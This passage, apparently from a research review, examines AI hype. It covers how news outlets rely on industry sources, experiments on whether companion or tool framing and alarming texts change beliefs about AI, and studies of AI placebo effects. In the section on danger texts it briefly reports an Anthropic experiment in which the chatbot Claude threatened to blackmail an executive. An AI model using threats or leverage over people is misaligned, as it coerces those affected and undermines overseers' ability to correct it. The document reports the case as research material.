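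Musk's forecast was specific enough for people to see that it had failed. Anthropic's 2025 forecast of "powerful AI" also has a date and a description, although people may argue over whether a system that proves theorems but misjudges office work matches Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines". Altman's claim of a "PhD-level expert in anything" has neither a date nor a test, so no later result could prove him wrong.

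## How do news outlets cover AI, and how much do they take from companies?

Researchers have mostly used content analysis to study whether journalists repeat, check or ignore what AI companies announce. They largely agree that AI news relies heavily on company products and sources. They agree less about whether the coverage is favourable, partly because it has grown more critical and partly because an article can quote mainly executives and still criticise them.

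### British coverage in 2018

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream UK news outlets, four years before ChatGPT. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, including smartphones, running shoes and sex robots. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was almost twice the share from universities and six times the share from government. Elon Musk was mentioned in 12% of the articles.

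People sometimes misquote the 33% figure for industry. Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) describes it as a share of articles, but Nielsen's later review of the research, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, gives it as a share of the different sources that the articles cited. At 33%, industry was the largest group of sources but not a majority.

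The Reuters Institute's follow-up study, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, examined news mentions of the 150 most cited AI academics in the UK and the US and found that a very small number of them received most of the mentions.

An article about a new product can still be sceptical, so the 60% figure alone doesn't show that reporters believed the companies. Brennen and colleagues give better evidence from a closer reading, which found that outlets often presented AI as a capable solution to problems ranging from cancer to coffee delivery, and rarely asked whether it was the best one. Together, the articles led readers to expect "a collective of technologies capable of solving nearly any problem". No such technology existed in 2018, so anyone who believed this overrated AI.

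Studies from other countries found similar patterns. Nielsen reports that Canadian outlets covered AI more as business news than as science and included few critical voices. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and found that coverage was mostly positive and focused on economics. Nearly all of this research predates the chatbot boom.

### Whom reporters quote and what they conclude

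A study of American newspapers found a link between an article's tone and its sources. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles about AI from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. The articles were published between July 2021 and June 2022, so the study describes coverage shortly before ChatGPT's release. Three trained graduate students recorded 40 features of each article, including whom it cited and whether it stressed AI's benefits or its drawbacks. Their agreement was generally above 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

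Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. The balance differed sharply depending on whether an article cited people with a stake in the AI product it discussed. These people included both company staff and university researchers describing systems they had built.

| Sources cited in the article | Number of articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
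| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake, or no sources at all | 41 | 12% | 71% |

An article's subject may determine both its tone and its sources, so quoting an executive doesn't necessarily make a reporter more favourable. A reporter covering a product launch will phone the company, while a columnist worried about surveillance may quote nobody. The newspapers also differed, with benefits dominating in 58% of Wall Street Journal articles, 38% in the New York Times and 29% in the Washington Post.

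Vicsek and colleagues found that 21% of articles cited only people with a stake in AI but still stressed its drawbacks, with reporters raising the objections themselves. This was much more common in the New York Times than in the Wall Street Journal.

Most of the 208 articles contained neither grand promises nor disappointment. Promises, where they appeared, were usually a sentence or two from someone in the industry. Disappointment was more common than promises and sometimes filled a whole article. The New York Times used IBM's Watson as a warning about hype, and on 29 June 2022 the Wall Street Journal wrote that AI hype did not always match reality. Only five articles mentioned mass job losses. Terms such as "superintelligence" rarely appeared, and writers who used them tended to call them unrealistic.

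ChatGPT came out five months after that Wall Street Journal article. Many of the faults reporters described were real, but a reader who used them to predict the next few years would have badly underestimated AI. Vicsek and colleagues argue that reporting on present limitations can imply that little will change. They also found that 41% of the articles compared the present with the future, and that most of these expected improvement.

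Corvinus University of Budapest promoted the study under the title *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI's future as much as the technology* (2026), a much larger claim than the evidence supports. The researchers counted what newspapers printed and did not test whether the coverage changed AI's development. They argue that it could, based on earlier work on how expectations attract investment and influence regulation.

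### Coverage since ChatGPT

People from technology companies still dominated the New York Times's AI reporting after ChatGPT. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) studied a sample of its articles from January to March 2024. People in the commercial technology industry made up 67% of those quoted and 61% of those mentioned, while people from civil society organisations made up 3.5% of those mentioned. Barakat noted that the newspaper called industry staff "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert".

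Barakat counted quotations in one newspaper over three months, so the result doesn't show that industry's share of sources doubled from the 33% in the British study. Articles about a company naturally quote its staff, who may also be the only people who know how an unreleased model works. Barakat is more persuasive about the labels, since calling only academics "outside" experts suggests that the real experts work for the companies.

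Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared news sentences about AI from before and after ChatGPT's launch in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They sorted the sentences by the kind of situation described, such as someone making a statement or leading an organisation. References to leaders became relatively more common after the launch, which they interpret as a possible sign of AI's growing importance in business and politics.

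Executives were still prominent in 2026. In *Perceptions of AI*, Sanchis (2026) analysed 6,006 articles published between January and June by 500 leading outlets in 45 markets. Chief executives made up 30% of the commentators and other senior executives 25%, compared with 22% for regulators and 14% for academics. Among the ten most prominent technology chief executives, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei received 75% of the attention.

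Yet the coverage became less favourable. Sanchis rated 57% of articles positive in 2025 and 47% in the first half of 2026, while the negative share rose from 13% to 28%. The figures come from CARMA, a company that sells media analysis to public relations departments, and Sanchis does not explain the rating method. The rise in negative articles is large, though, and Vicsek and colleagues cite other studies that found more emphasis on risks after ChatGPT. But in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), which covers 703 English-language outlets, the tone was optimistic overall and more reserved on regulation and security.

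### Hostile coverage can still make AI look capable

A negative article about AI may make it look more capable. According to Sanchis, critical reporting in 2026 moved away from doubting AI's potential and towards cybercrime, lawsuits, job losses and war. A story about criminals using AI to break into banks, for example, makes AI look both dangerous and capable.

Negative coverage of layoffs can still spread a company's claims about AI. Sanchis found that 11% of coverage of chief executives and AI concerned layoffs, and that 52% of those articles were negative and 18% positive. Suppose an insurance company announces that it will cut 500 claims handlers because AI can now do much of their work. A newspaper might condemn the company but repeat the claim about AI without checking it, even though the company may have needed to save money anyway. An analyst would record the article as negative,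 but a reader could come away thinking that AI can do the work of 500 people.

Most content analyses measure tone, so they can't detect this. Vicsek and colleagues came closer by recording what articles said about performance. They found that 53% of articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, 57% described it as fast, capable or working well, and some did both.

*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* covers descriptions of AI as a thinking being in 18,032 articles published from 2022 to 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. Such descriptions were present but not dominant, and they varied more between outlets than between regions.

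### How company material becomes news

Companies set the timing of AI coverage. A new model is news on the day the company releases it, and rival outlets will publish within hours, but a story about how well last year's model works in hospitals has no obvious publication date. This helps explain why so many of the British articles in 2018 were about announcements.

Reporters then have little time to check the claims. They could repeat OpenAI's bar exam ranking for GPT-4 immediately, but the re-evaluation showing it was misleading didn't appear until the following year. Few outlets have the staff for that kind of work. Brennen cited cuts in specialist reporting, including science and technology journalism, as background to the British findings. Some checks are quicker. Bloomberg's columnist could expose the staged Gemini video within a day because Google had published an account of how it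 made the demonstration.

Companies can also choose which reporters try a product early or interview the chief executive, often under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. A reporter briefed the day before a launch can prepare a better article than one who starts with the press release, but depends on the company for most of the facts. Some reporters may soften criticism for fear of losing the next interview. None of the content analyses measured the effect of access, so its importance is uncertain. They did not test the effects of who owns an outlet either, or of deals in which AI companies pay publishers for their articles.

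Executives' forecasts are especially easy to report. A prediction that AI will transform medicine within five years makes a good headline, needs no testing and can't be proved wrong right away. Adding "Altman said" keeps the sentence accurate even if the prediction is wrong. A careful newspaper can therefore publish a series of accurate quotations that together mislead readers, without anyone intending it. *AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), which introduces a special issue of the journal *Digital Journalism*, similarly traces hype to the norms of journalism and digital media, the prestige of technical experts and the promises of technology leaders.

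Executives can also avoid reporters altogether. Sanchis found that they increasingly use podcasts to present a positive view of AI at length.

The same habits can produce frightening coverage, because journalists can quote a chief executive's warning as easily as a promise. Nielsen describes the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who argues that journalists chasing dramatic stories give too much space to claims that AI could cause human extinction.

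### Differences between countries

North American news coverage of AI is unusually negative, but its coverage of other subjects is negative too. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, collected 8,924 AI-focused articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. For comparison, they added 4,000 articles that mentioned AI or matched the search by accident, such as stories about Air India.

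The researchers asked two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate each article's tone and sum up its moral in a sentence and a few keywords. The keywords for North American articles tended to be words like "risk", "greed" and "exploitation", while those for articles from other regions more often included "progress" and "cooperation". Human readers judged most of the keywords at least moderately relevant, although the two models often chose different ones.

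Piper and Pearman estimated that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13–15% in the other regions. But 41% of the North American comparison articles were negative, so these newspapers covered AI less negatively than their other subjects.

They also estimated that North American articles about AI were 15 points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, or five points after adjusting for tone. This result is less informative than the comparison with other subjects, because cautionary stories are usually negative and adjusting for tone removes part of what they wanted to measure.

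The regional differences may also partly reflect the choice of outlets, since 12 organisations across four regions average three per region. In the dataset behind *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the Guardian supplied 38% of the British articles and the Times of India 47% of the Indian ones, so a single outlet can have a large effect on a country's results. English-language newspapers in China may also differ from what most Chinese people read.

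Public opinion varies in a broadly similar way. Stanford HAI reports that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI, while North Americans and Europeans expect less from it. According to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* (2026), an earlier CARMA study found that in Saudi Arabia, where the media mostly present AI as an opportunity, public excitement was 20 points above the global average.

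Positive news coverage may make people optimistic about AI, or editors may be writing for readers who are already optimistic. Governments, economic growth and experience of earlier technologies could also influence both coverage and opinion. Little research could separate these explanations. Of the studies of public attitudes that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 28.3% covered the United States, and only 10.4% compared several countries.

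### When the press and the public move apart

Content analyses describe news coverage but do not show whether readers absorbed it. Vicsek and colleagues themselves write that audiences rarely, if ever, simply adopt the frames they see in the news, and that education, values and experience of a subject affect how they respond.

Sanchis combined the analysis of articles with a survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries. The share of coverage expressing trust in AI fell from 35% in 2025 to 26% in 2026, while the share of respondents who chose trust rose from 28% to 33%. Elsewhere, Sanchis gives the survey figures as 26% and 30%.

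The survey asked people which emotion they felt most strongly about AI, and trust was one option. A person whose excitement had faded could move into the "trust" group without trusting AI any more than before. The rise in that group is therefore weak evidence that people came to rely on AI, though it suggests that they were not simply copying the mood of the news.

Sanchis gives two explanations for the rise that are hard to reconcile. One is that articles presenting AI as a "trusted partner" seem to have persuaded people. The other is that people formed their views by using AI themselves, since the press as a whole had become less trusting. Both are possible, but the survey could not test either.

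In the United States, opinion of AI became more negative as global news coverage did. Gallup found in 2026 that views had cooled most among young adults. Critical news may have contributed, but so may worries about finding work, which would affect young people whether or not they followed the news.

Readers may also discount company claims that journalists pass on unchecked. In Sanchis's survey, nearly six in ten people said many companies exaggerate their use of AI. Academics were the most trusted commentators and chief executives were among the least trusted, though the press quoted chief executives about twice as often as academics.

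## Does the way AI is described change what people believe about it?

Several research teams have tested this by randomly giving people different descriptions of AI and comparing their beliefs afterwards. Descriptions that made new claims about AI usually shifted beliefs a little. Rewording the same claims usually made no detectable difference.

### Machine, tool or companion

Chen and colleagues made three videos that gave the same explanation of how language models learn from data but differed in one section. The machine video explained how a model produces text, the tool video described tasks that models are good for, and the companion video presented models as possible social partners with intentions. In November 2024, 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far language models have 40 mental capacities,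 such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The machine and tool groups together averaged about 2.39, close to the 2.44 of people who watched no video. Describing a model as a machine or tool therefore did little to reduce people's belief that it has a mind.

The 40 capacities fell into three groups:

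| Type of capacity | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and knowing things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions and being self-aware | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video mentioned five of the 40 capacities, and the difference remained when Chen and colleagues left those five out. Viewers had apparently drawn wider conclusions about what kind of thing a language model is, rather than just repeating what they had heard.

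The overall shift of 0.36 points is 6% of the distance from one end of the scale to the other. The margins of error that Chen and colleagues report imply a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's ratings differ, of about 0.8 points, so the video moved the average by a little over 0.4 standard deviations. If you picked one companion viewer and one person from the other groups at random, the companion viewer would give the higher rating about six times in ten, compared with five in ten if the video had no effect.

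That is a sizeable effect for a video under five minutes long, but all groups still rated cognitive capacities far above emotional ones. Even companion viewers rated emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale.

Watching any of the videos also made people more confident in their ratings (4.95 out of 7, compared with 4.47 for those who watched none). A message can therefore make people more certain of a belief without changing it.

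### More mind, but no more reliance

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of whether the videos changed behaviour. Participants answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. Each question came with an answer from Theta, a made-up chatbot. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, one began with the claim that divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal, followed by the claim that diving there is banned.

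The companion video again raised people's ratings of mental capacities, but it did not make them rely more on the chatbot. Companion viewers gave the same answer as Theta 76.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for people who had watched nothing, 75.1% for machine viewers and 74.4% for tool viewers. These differences could easily be due to chance.

The machine video may have made people more alert to contradictions. People who watched it agreed with 87% of Theta's consistent answers and 57% of its self-contradictory ones, compared with 85% and 62% across all the groups. This did not protect them from wrong answers in general, because Theta's consistent answers were just as likely to be wrong.

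These results suggest that the companion video mostly changed how much people attributed minds to language models. If it had also convinced them that the models are more capable, they would probably have followed Theta's answers more often. The companion group also reported less trust in models' output than the tool group (4.31 versus 4.77 out of 7). But words such as "reasoning" are ambiguous, so the higher cognitive ratings may partly reflect a stronger belief in the models' capabilities that this quiz did not detect.

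Ratings of the five cognitive capacities included in both rounds also fell, from 5.58 to 5.22, although the models had improved a great deal in the nine months between them. Chen and colleagues suggest that ratings fell because people had become more familiar with the technology. The researchers had also switched from screening participants by their knowledge of AI to screening them by how often they used it, so the second group may have been different to begin with.

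### The same articles with different verbs

The companion video differed from the others in both its words and its claims. Hou and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the words. They took three published articles about language models and three about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products, and wrote two versions of each with the same facts. The human-like version used verbs that people associate with humans and described AI as acting, as in "AI is crafting content". The plain version used verbs less associated with humans and described AI as something people use, as in "AI is being used to produce content".

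Between January and May 2026, 718 US adults read one of these sets. They answered questions before and after reading about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will match or replace workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues turned the answers into 13 measures. On 12 of them, the evidence favoured no difference between the human-like and plain versions. The result was inconclusive for the other measure, which covered whether people think AI will be as good as human teachers in 10 to 20 years.

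Hou and colleagues measured this evidence with Bayes factors. On AI's effect on society, the Bayes factor was 8.21, meaning that people's answers were 8.21 times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it did. A reader who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be about 89% sure that the wording made no difference (8.21 divided by 9.21), and one who had been 80% sure that it mattered should now be about 67% sure that it didn't.

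Bayes factors suit the question better than the more common p-values. A high p-value can mean either that there was no effect or that the experiment had too few participants to find one. A Bayes factor near 1 indicates too little information, while a large one in favour of no difference is evidence that there is none. Hou and colleagues counted factors above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong. Their 12 results ranged from 3.82 to 9.17, so all were moderate.

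A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. For questions on a five-point scale, Hou and colleagues assumed that wording would probably shift answers by no more than about half a point in either direction. The human-like articles raised people's ratings of AI's effect on society by only about 0.03 points more than the plain ones did. An effect in proportion to the companion video's would have been about 0.24 points, which the experiment would probably have detected, but it can't rule out an effect a tenth of that size.

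The results are weakest on the questions closest to what people believe AI can do. Among people who read articles that described language models in human-like terms and gave a definite answer, 39% expected AI to match doctors within 10 to 20 years, both before and after reading. Among readers of the plain version, the figure fell from 40% to 35%. The share expecting AI to match teachers rose from 30% to 34% after the human-like version. These differences are in the direction that critics of human-like language would predict, but both comparisons were inconclusive. With the articles about recommendation systems, the share for doctors instead fell more after the human-like version.

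### What a frightening text changed

Another 97 people read three texts about the dangers of AI. One was a report by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, on catastrophic risks. Another was a New York Times article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google. The third was Anthropic's account of an experiment in which its chatbot Claude threatened to blackmail an executive.

The table shows how much average ratings changed on three questions with five-point scales. The neutral columns give the range across the four groups who read the ordinary articles.

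| Question | Change after neutral articles | Change after danger texts |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive effect on society | +0.05 to +0.13 | −0.40 |
| Safety testing can prevent harm | +0.13 to +0.27 | −0.32 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.75 to −0.29 | −0.14 |

The Bayes factors in favour of an effect were 147,324 for the change in views on society and 36.87 for safety testing. Hou and colleagues compared the danger group's answers before and after reading, without subtracting the change in the neutral groups. That makes little difference for the question about society, which was identical both times. But the questions about safety testing changed, and the neutral groups became more confident, so the before-and-after figures probably understate the effect of the danger texts.

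The same problem may have hidden an effect on fear of losing control. Before reading, people judged mild statements, such as that AI can influence opinions. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, probably because the later statements were harder to accept, but it fell least among people who read the danger texts. Hou and colleagues classed this result as inconclusive, but a comparison with the neutral groups suggests that the danger texts made people somewhat more worried about control.

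The danger texts had no overall effect on whether people thought AI would match or replace human workers. On one of these questions, the share who expected AI to put human experts out of a job rose by nine percentage points, but the evidence fell just short of the researchers' threshold. Reading about AI blackmail and catastrophe made people think worse of AI, but did not clearly make them think it would be a better doctor or teacher.

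Hou and colleagues also asked people to describe a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, before and after reading, to see whether they would pick up human-like language. A language model counted the human-like phrases, and the researchers checked a sample of its work.

The results of this writing task are hard to interpret. Hou and colleagues say there is "strong evidence" that the danger texts increased human-like language, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.671, which is inconclusive by their own rule. They also report a factor of 17.964 for no difference between the two versions of the language-model articles, about twice as large as any of their main results on wording. A misplaced decimal point could explain either figure. The paper's appendices list Bayes factors only for the 13 survey measures and omit the average number of phrases, so readers can't use them to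 check either figure. It is safer to treat the effect on people's own language as unknown.

### Product descriptions and labels

Two earlier experiments also found that wording had little effect on how people judged AI products. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) used 16 invented products in eight pairs, such as two legal advisers called Judy and JurisDecide. Each product had a human-like description and a plain one, both under 80 words. Each of the 954 participants saw one product from every pair described in human-like terms and the other in plain terms, and chose the one they would trust more or the one they thought would give better output.

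Overall, people chose the product with the human-like description 51% of the time on both questions, which is no better than chance. Human-like descriptions did better for recommendation systems and personal assistants, while plain descriptions did better for drones in the first of the two studies. But the researchers ran many comparisons, and the drone result disappeared in the second study, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

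People's comments suggest they were judging the task more than the language. One would trust AI more "to transport goods than people". Others distrusted both products and chose the one that would do less damage if it failed. A forced choice doesn't reveal this distrust or any effect that human-like language had on both products at once.

In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then asked them about AI that assists drivers. The label made no detectable difference to how competent people thought the AI was, how confident they would feel driving with it or how much they would blame it for a bad outcome. People in the "trustworthy" group were more likely to agree that the AI "cares about our well-being". They also thought it would be slightly easier to learn to use, though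 this result was barely statistically significant.

Dorsch and Deroy point out that their definition of trustworthy AI included the requirement that it care about ethical norms. Participants may have been repeating the definition, in which case their answers changed because of a claim about caring rather than the word "trustworthy".

A name alone can also suggest what a product does, as "Autopilot" did in the insurance institute's 2019 survey of drivers. Respondents had only the name to judge by. Hou and colleagues' participants instead read seven or eight pages explaining how the technology works, so the choice of verb may have influenced them less.

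### Why the results can both be true

The companion video presented a language model as a possible social partner with intentions, whereas Hou and colleagues' human-like articles described the same abilities as the plain articles did. The results may therefore differ because people respond to what a text claims and mostly ignore how human its verbs are. The danger texts support this explanation, since they made new claims and changed people's views.

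The two experiments also measured different things. Chen and colleagues asked about mental capacities, while Hou and colleagues asked about jobs, safety, responsibility and society. A verb such as "thinks" might make people more likely to attribute a mind to AI without changing their views on AI and employment. The wording experiment didn't test this possibility because nobody in it rated whether AI has intentions or feelings. Researchers could test it by giving Chen and colleagues' list of 40 capacities to people who had read the two versions of the articles.

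The experiments on anthropomorphic language provide little support for Bender and Inie's fear that it makes people overrate AI, at least after a single reading. But most of them measured trust or general attitudes instead of asking participants what a particular system could do. Trust also dominates the wider research. Biały and colleagues found that papers used the word more than 100 times on average.

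Human-like wording may even reduce trust. For *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) asked 862 people in Germany to read a news-style article that stressed either AI's risks or its progress, in either human-like or machine-like terms. People trusted AI more after reading about progress, and machine-like wording increased their trust further. This fits with Chen and colleagues' finding that people shown AI as a tool trusted models' output more than people shown it as a companion. A company that wants people to trust its product may therefore do better to describe it as a good tool than as a friend.

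### Arguments for and against AI

Experiments on news stories and arguments usually change the content of the message, and their effects are easier to detect. Very short messages have little effect, however. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), US participants read a sentence saying that AI could improve lives, a sentence saying that it could end humanity, or no sentence. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the frightening one and 58% without either. Pictures of virtual assistants, robots or menacing film characters made no difference.

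Longer messages had larger effects. In May 2024, about 3,000 Americans took part in an experiment with mock news articles of roughly 400 words. One group read about AI's benefits for jobs, health care, safety and education, another read about its risks in the same areas, and a control group read only a short definition of AI. Participants then rated AI's likely effects on a seven-point scale. The article about benefits raised ratings by 0.40 points compared with the control group, and the article about risks lowered them by 0.80.

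The article about risks may have had twice the effect because people take warnings more seriously than promises, or because they had heard the promises so often that another article added less. Either explanation would be a problem for companies that hope to win the public over with optimistic messages.

Optimistic messages about AI can affect what people want governments to do. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested messages about AI and the environment on 2,142 Americans. Positive messages made people more optimistic about AI's environmental impact, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI. Messages about scientific agreement also increased support for AI in both experiments in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026).

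Warnings about AI can raise people's estimates of its capabilities. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, run between February and June 2024. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity. Others saw headlines about present harms such as bias, headlines about AI's benefits, or no headlines.

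The headlines about threats to humanity raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. As a share of the scale, these effects are about as large as that of the companion video. The evidence was weaker on a ten-point scale, where the rise of 0.31 points was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

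The first experiment also mixed two ideas in one question by asking how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone could give a higher rating because they thought AI was more powerful or because they thought people were more likely to misuse it. Hoes and Gilardi later added separate questions about how likely each outcome was and how serious it would be.

They also tested Luccioni and LaCroix's claim that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already causes, and found no consistent evidence for it. People rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, even after seeing the headlines about existential risk.

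A message that changes a belief may not move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested different arguments about AI risk on 1,063 people. Arguments about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and arguments about human extinction had the least, in every demographic group.

### From experiments to real adverts

None of these experiments tested a real AI advert. The closest material was an edited press release for OpenAI's o1-preview model, which Hou and colleagues included among their articles on language models. It said that the model worked through problems in depth and performed about as well as PhD students on difficult tests. Even so, readers' forecasts for AI doctors either stayed the same or fell. This is only weak evidence about company claims, because everyone who read the press release also read two other articles, and no comparison group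 read those two articles without it.

The studies by Chen et al., Hou et al., Inie et al. and Hoes et al. all used participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. These samples can differ from the public. In Hou et al.'s experiment, the median age was 37, only 7% of participants were over 60, and 89% had used a chatbot. Older people who have never used a chatbot may have less settled views, so a company's description could influence them more.

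Paid participants are also unusually attentive. Hou and colleagues excluded people who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, and Chen and colleagues asked viewers to write down something they had learned. Someone who sees an advert between two videos has no such reason to concentrate. Seeing an advert once may therefore have less effect than these experiments suggest, but an advertiser can show it to the same person 50 times.

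Most participants answered their final questions within minutes of reading or watching. Some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, especially if they were asked whether AI was good for society right after reading three alarming articles. A follow-up survey a week or a month later would show whether the change lasted and make the connection with the articles less obvious.

People outside a laboratory also hear several messages about AI. In a single day, someone might see an advert for a helpful assistant, a headline about layoffs and a friend's post about a chatbot's mistake. The experiments on benefits and risks gave each person only one side, so they can't show which message would have more influence on people who hear both.

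Advocacy and research groups test their messages too. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes research that tested metaphors, values and other ways of discussing AI's effects on society with 8,255 people across the United States between December 2022 and August 2024. Companies also test adverts on random groups of customers, but usually to see whether people click or buy, and they have little reason to publish the results. A fairer test of companies' influence would randomly show people a promotional video that a company has already released, ask what they think the product can do, and compare their answers with its actual performance.

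## Do beliefs about AI survive using it?

Outside a laboratory, people can try a chatbot for themselves, but this may not show them whether a company's claims about it are true, because their expectations can change how they use it, how they rate it and whether they notice its mistakes. Psychologists call these expectation effects. The best-known is the placebo effect, in which patients feel better after a treatment with no active ingredient because they believe it will work.

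Polls can't show whether using AI corrects people's beliefs about it. Frequent users rate AI more highly than other people do, but they may have started using it because they already thought well of it. Experiments can test the effect of use more directly by giving people different descriptions of the same system and then letting them use it.

### Told that a chatbot cares

In 2023 Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT and Arizona State University asked 310 people to talk to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, the researchers first told each person one of three things, chosen at random: that the chatbot cared about their well-being, that it had no motives, or that it would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, then a powerful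 language model, and half to a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program.

After using the chatbot, 88% of the people who had heard that it cared believed what they had heard, compared with 79% of those who had heard that it had no motives and 44% of those who had heard that it was manipulative. The "caring" group also rated its mental health advice higher, although all three groups used the same software.

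Half an hour of use therefore weakened belief in the hostile description more than belief in the flattering one, which barely changed. The researchers suggest that people try to see the good in AI, as they do in each other. A simpler possibility is that people who see no sign of deception have a reason to doubt that the chatbot is a liar, while nothing in a friendly conversation contradicts the claim that it cares.

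The descriptions had more effect with GPT-3 than with ELIZA. People who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more warmly and it replied more warmly, so their belief produced some of the evidence for it. The difference between the groups grew as the conversations went on.

MIT News warns that a company could use such descriptions to make a chatbot seem more capable than it is, so that people follow bad advice. Whether people would follow the advice is less certain, since Chen and colleagues found that their companion video did not make viewers rely more on a chatbot's answers.

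A similar experiment from October 2026 found a weaker effect. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, 46 people recruited at fairs, shops and a museum spent 15 minutes with "Jackie", a companion made with the app Replika. Some had read that Jackie had a deep mind and emotions, and others that it was only a program. The first group rated how in step they could feel with Jackie 0.42 points higher on a seven-point scale. They did not rate its ability to inspire or improve them higher, and both groups were sceptical on average. The experiment was small, and the descriptions of Jackie that the two groups later chose did not differ reliably. About 85% of participants already used language models every week, so many may have had a settled idea of what Jackie was.

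### An AI that wasn't there

Researchers can isolate the effect of expectation more cleanly by promising AI help and providing none. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, analysed the results of 75 people who unscrambled letters to make words. Each person solved 40 puzzles without help and 40 with what they were told was an AI that read their stress through a webcam and adjusted the difficulty, but the puzzles did not adapt to them.

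People expected to solve about 24 of the 40 puzzles with the AI and 21 without it. They solved about 24 either way. Their forecast for working with the AI was almost exactly right, but they underestimated how many they could solve alone.

Ratings of performance fell from 4.29 to 2.95 on a seven-point scale once people had done the puzzles. The ratings fell by about as much for the unaided puzzles, so people had probably found the task harder than they expected rather than lost confidence in the AI. People still thought they had done better with the AI. In an earlier experiment by the same team, where each person received only one kind of help, the webcam AI did not reliably raise expectations, so the effect may depend on having something to compare the AI with.

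Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) used the same deception with an office mouse in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*. Their 28 students clicked on targets of various sizes and distances in a standard test of speed and accuracy. Before each round they read that the mouse was ordinary, that it had predictive AI, or that an AI was steering it with the help of a sensor under their other hand. Expected performance averaged 3.6 out of 7 for the ordinary mouse and about 5.6 for both fake AI versions.

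The students missed 8–9% of the targets in every round, and their ratings of effort and ease of use did not differ reliably. Yet in interviews many described the "AI" mouse as smoother or faster, and nobody suspected a deception. The jump in expectations may be inflated, because the researchers asked students to compare the "AI" mouse with the other versions right after a technical sales pitch. With a sample of 28, the study could also have missed small effects on performance.

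Warning people about an AI does not reliably lower their expectations of it. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told some participants that an AI was unreliable and had worsened earlier users' performance and raised their stress. These participants still expected to do better with it, and an online replication with 95 people found the same. In the laboratory, participants did somewhat better at telling letters apart when they thought the AI was on, whichever description they had read.

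A low star rating may make people think less of a model's answers even where a warning does not. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, offered 365 British adults a choice between a five-star and a three-star language model, which were secretly the same. Among the 173 who also saw energy labels, 68 chose the greener three-star model. They were less satisfied with it than the others were with the five-star one (a median score of 5.33 versus 6.00) and thought its answers slightly worse. Because people picked their own model, those who chose the greener one may have been harder to please. If the rating did cause the difference, names such as "mini" and "pro" could also affect how good the same answer seems.

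### The word "AI" on the label

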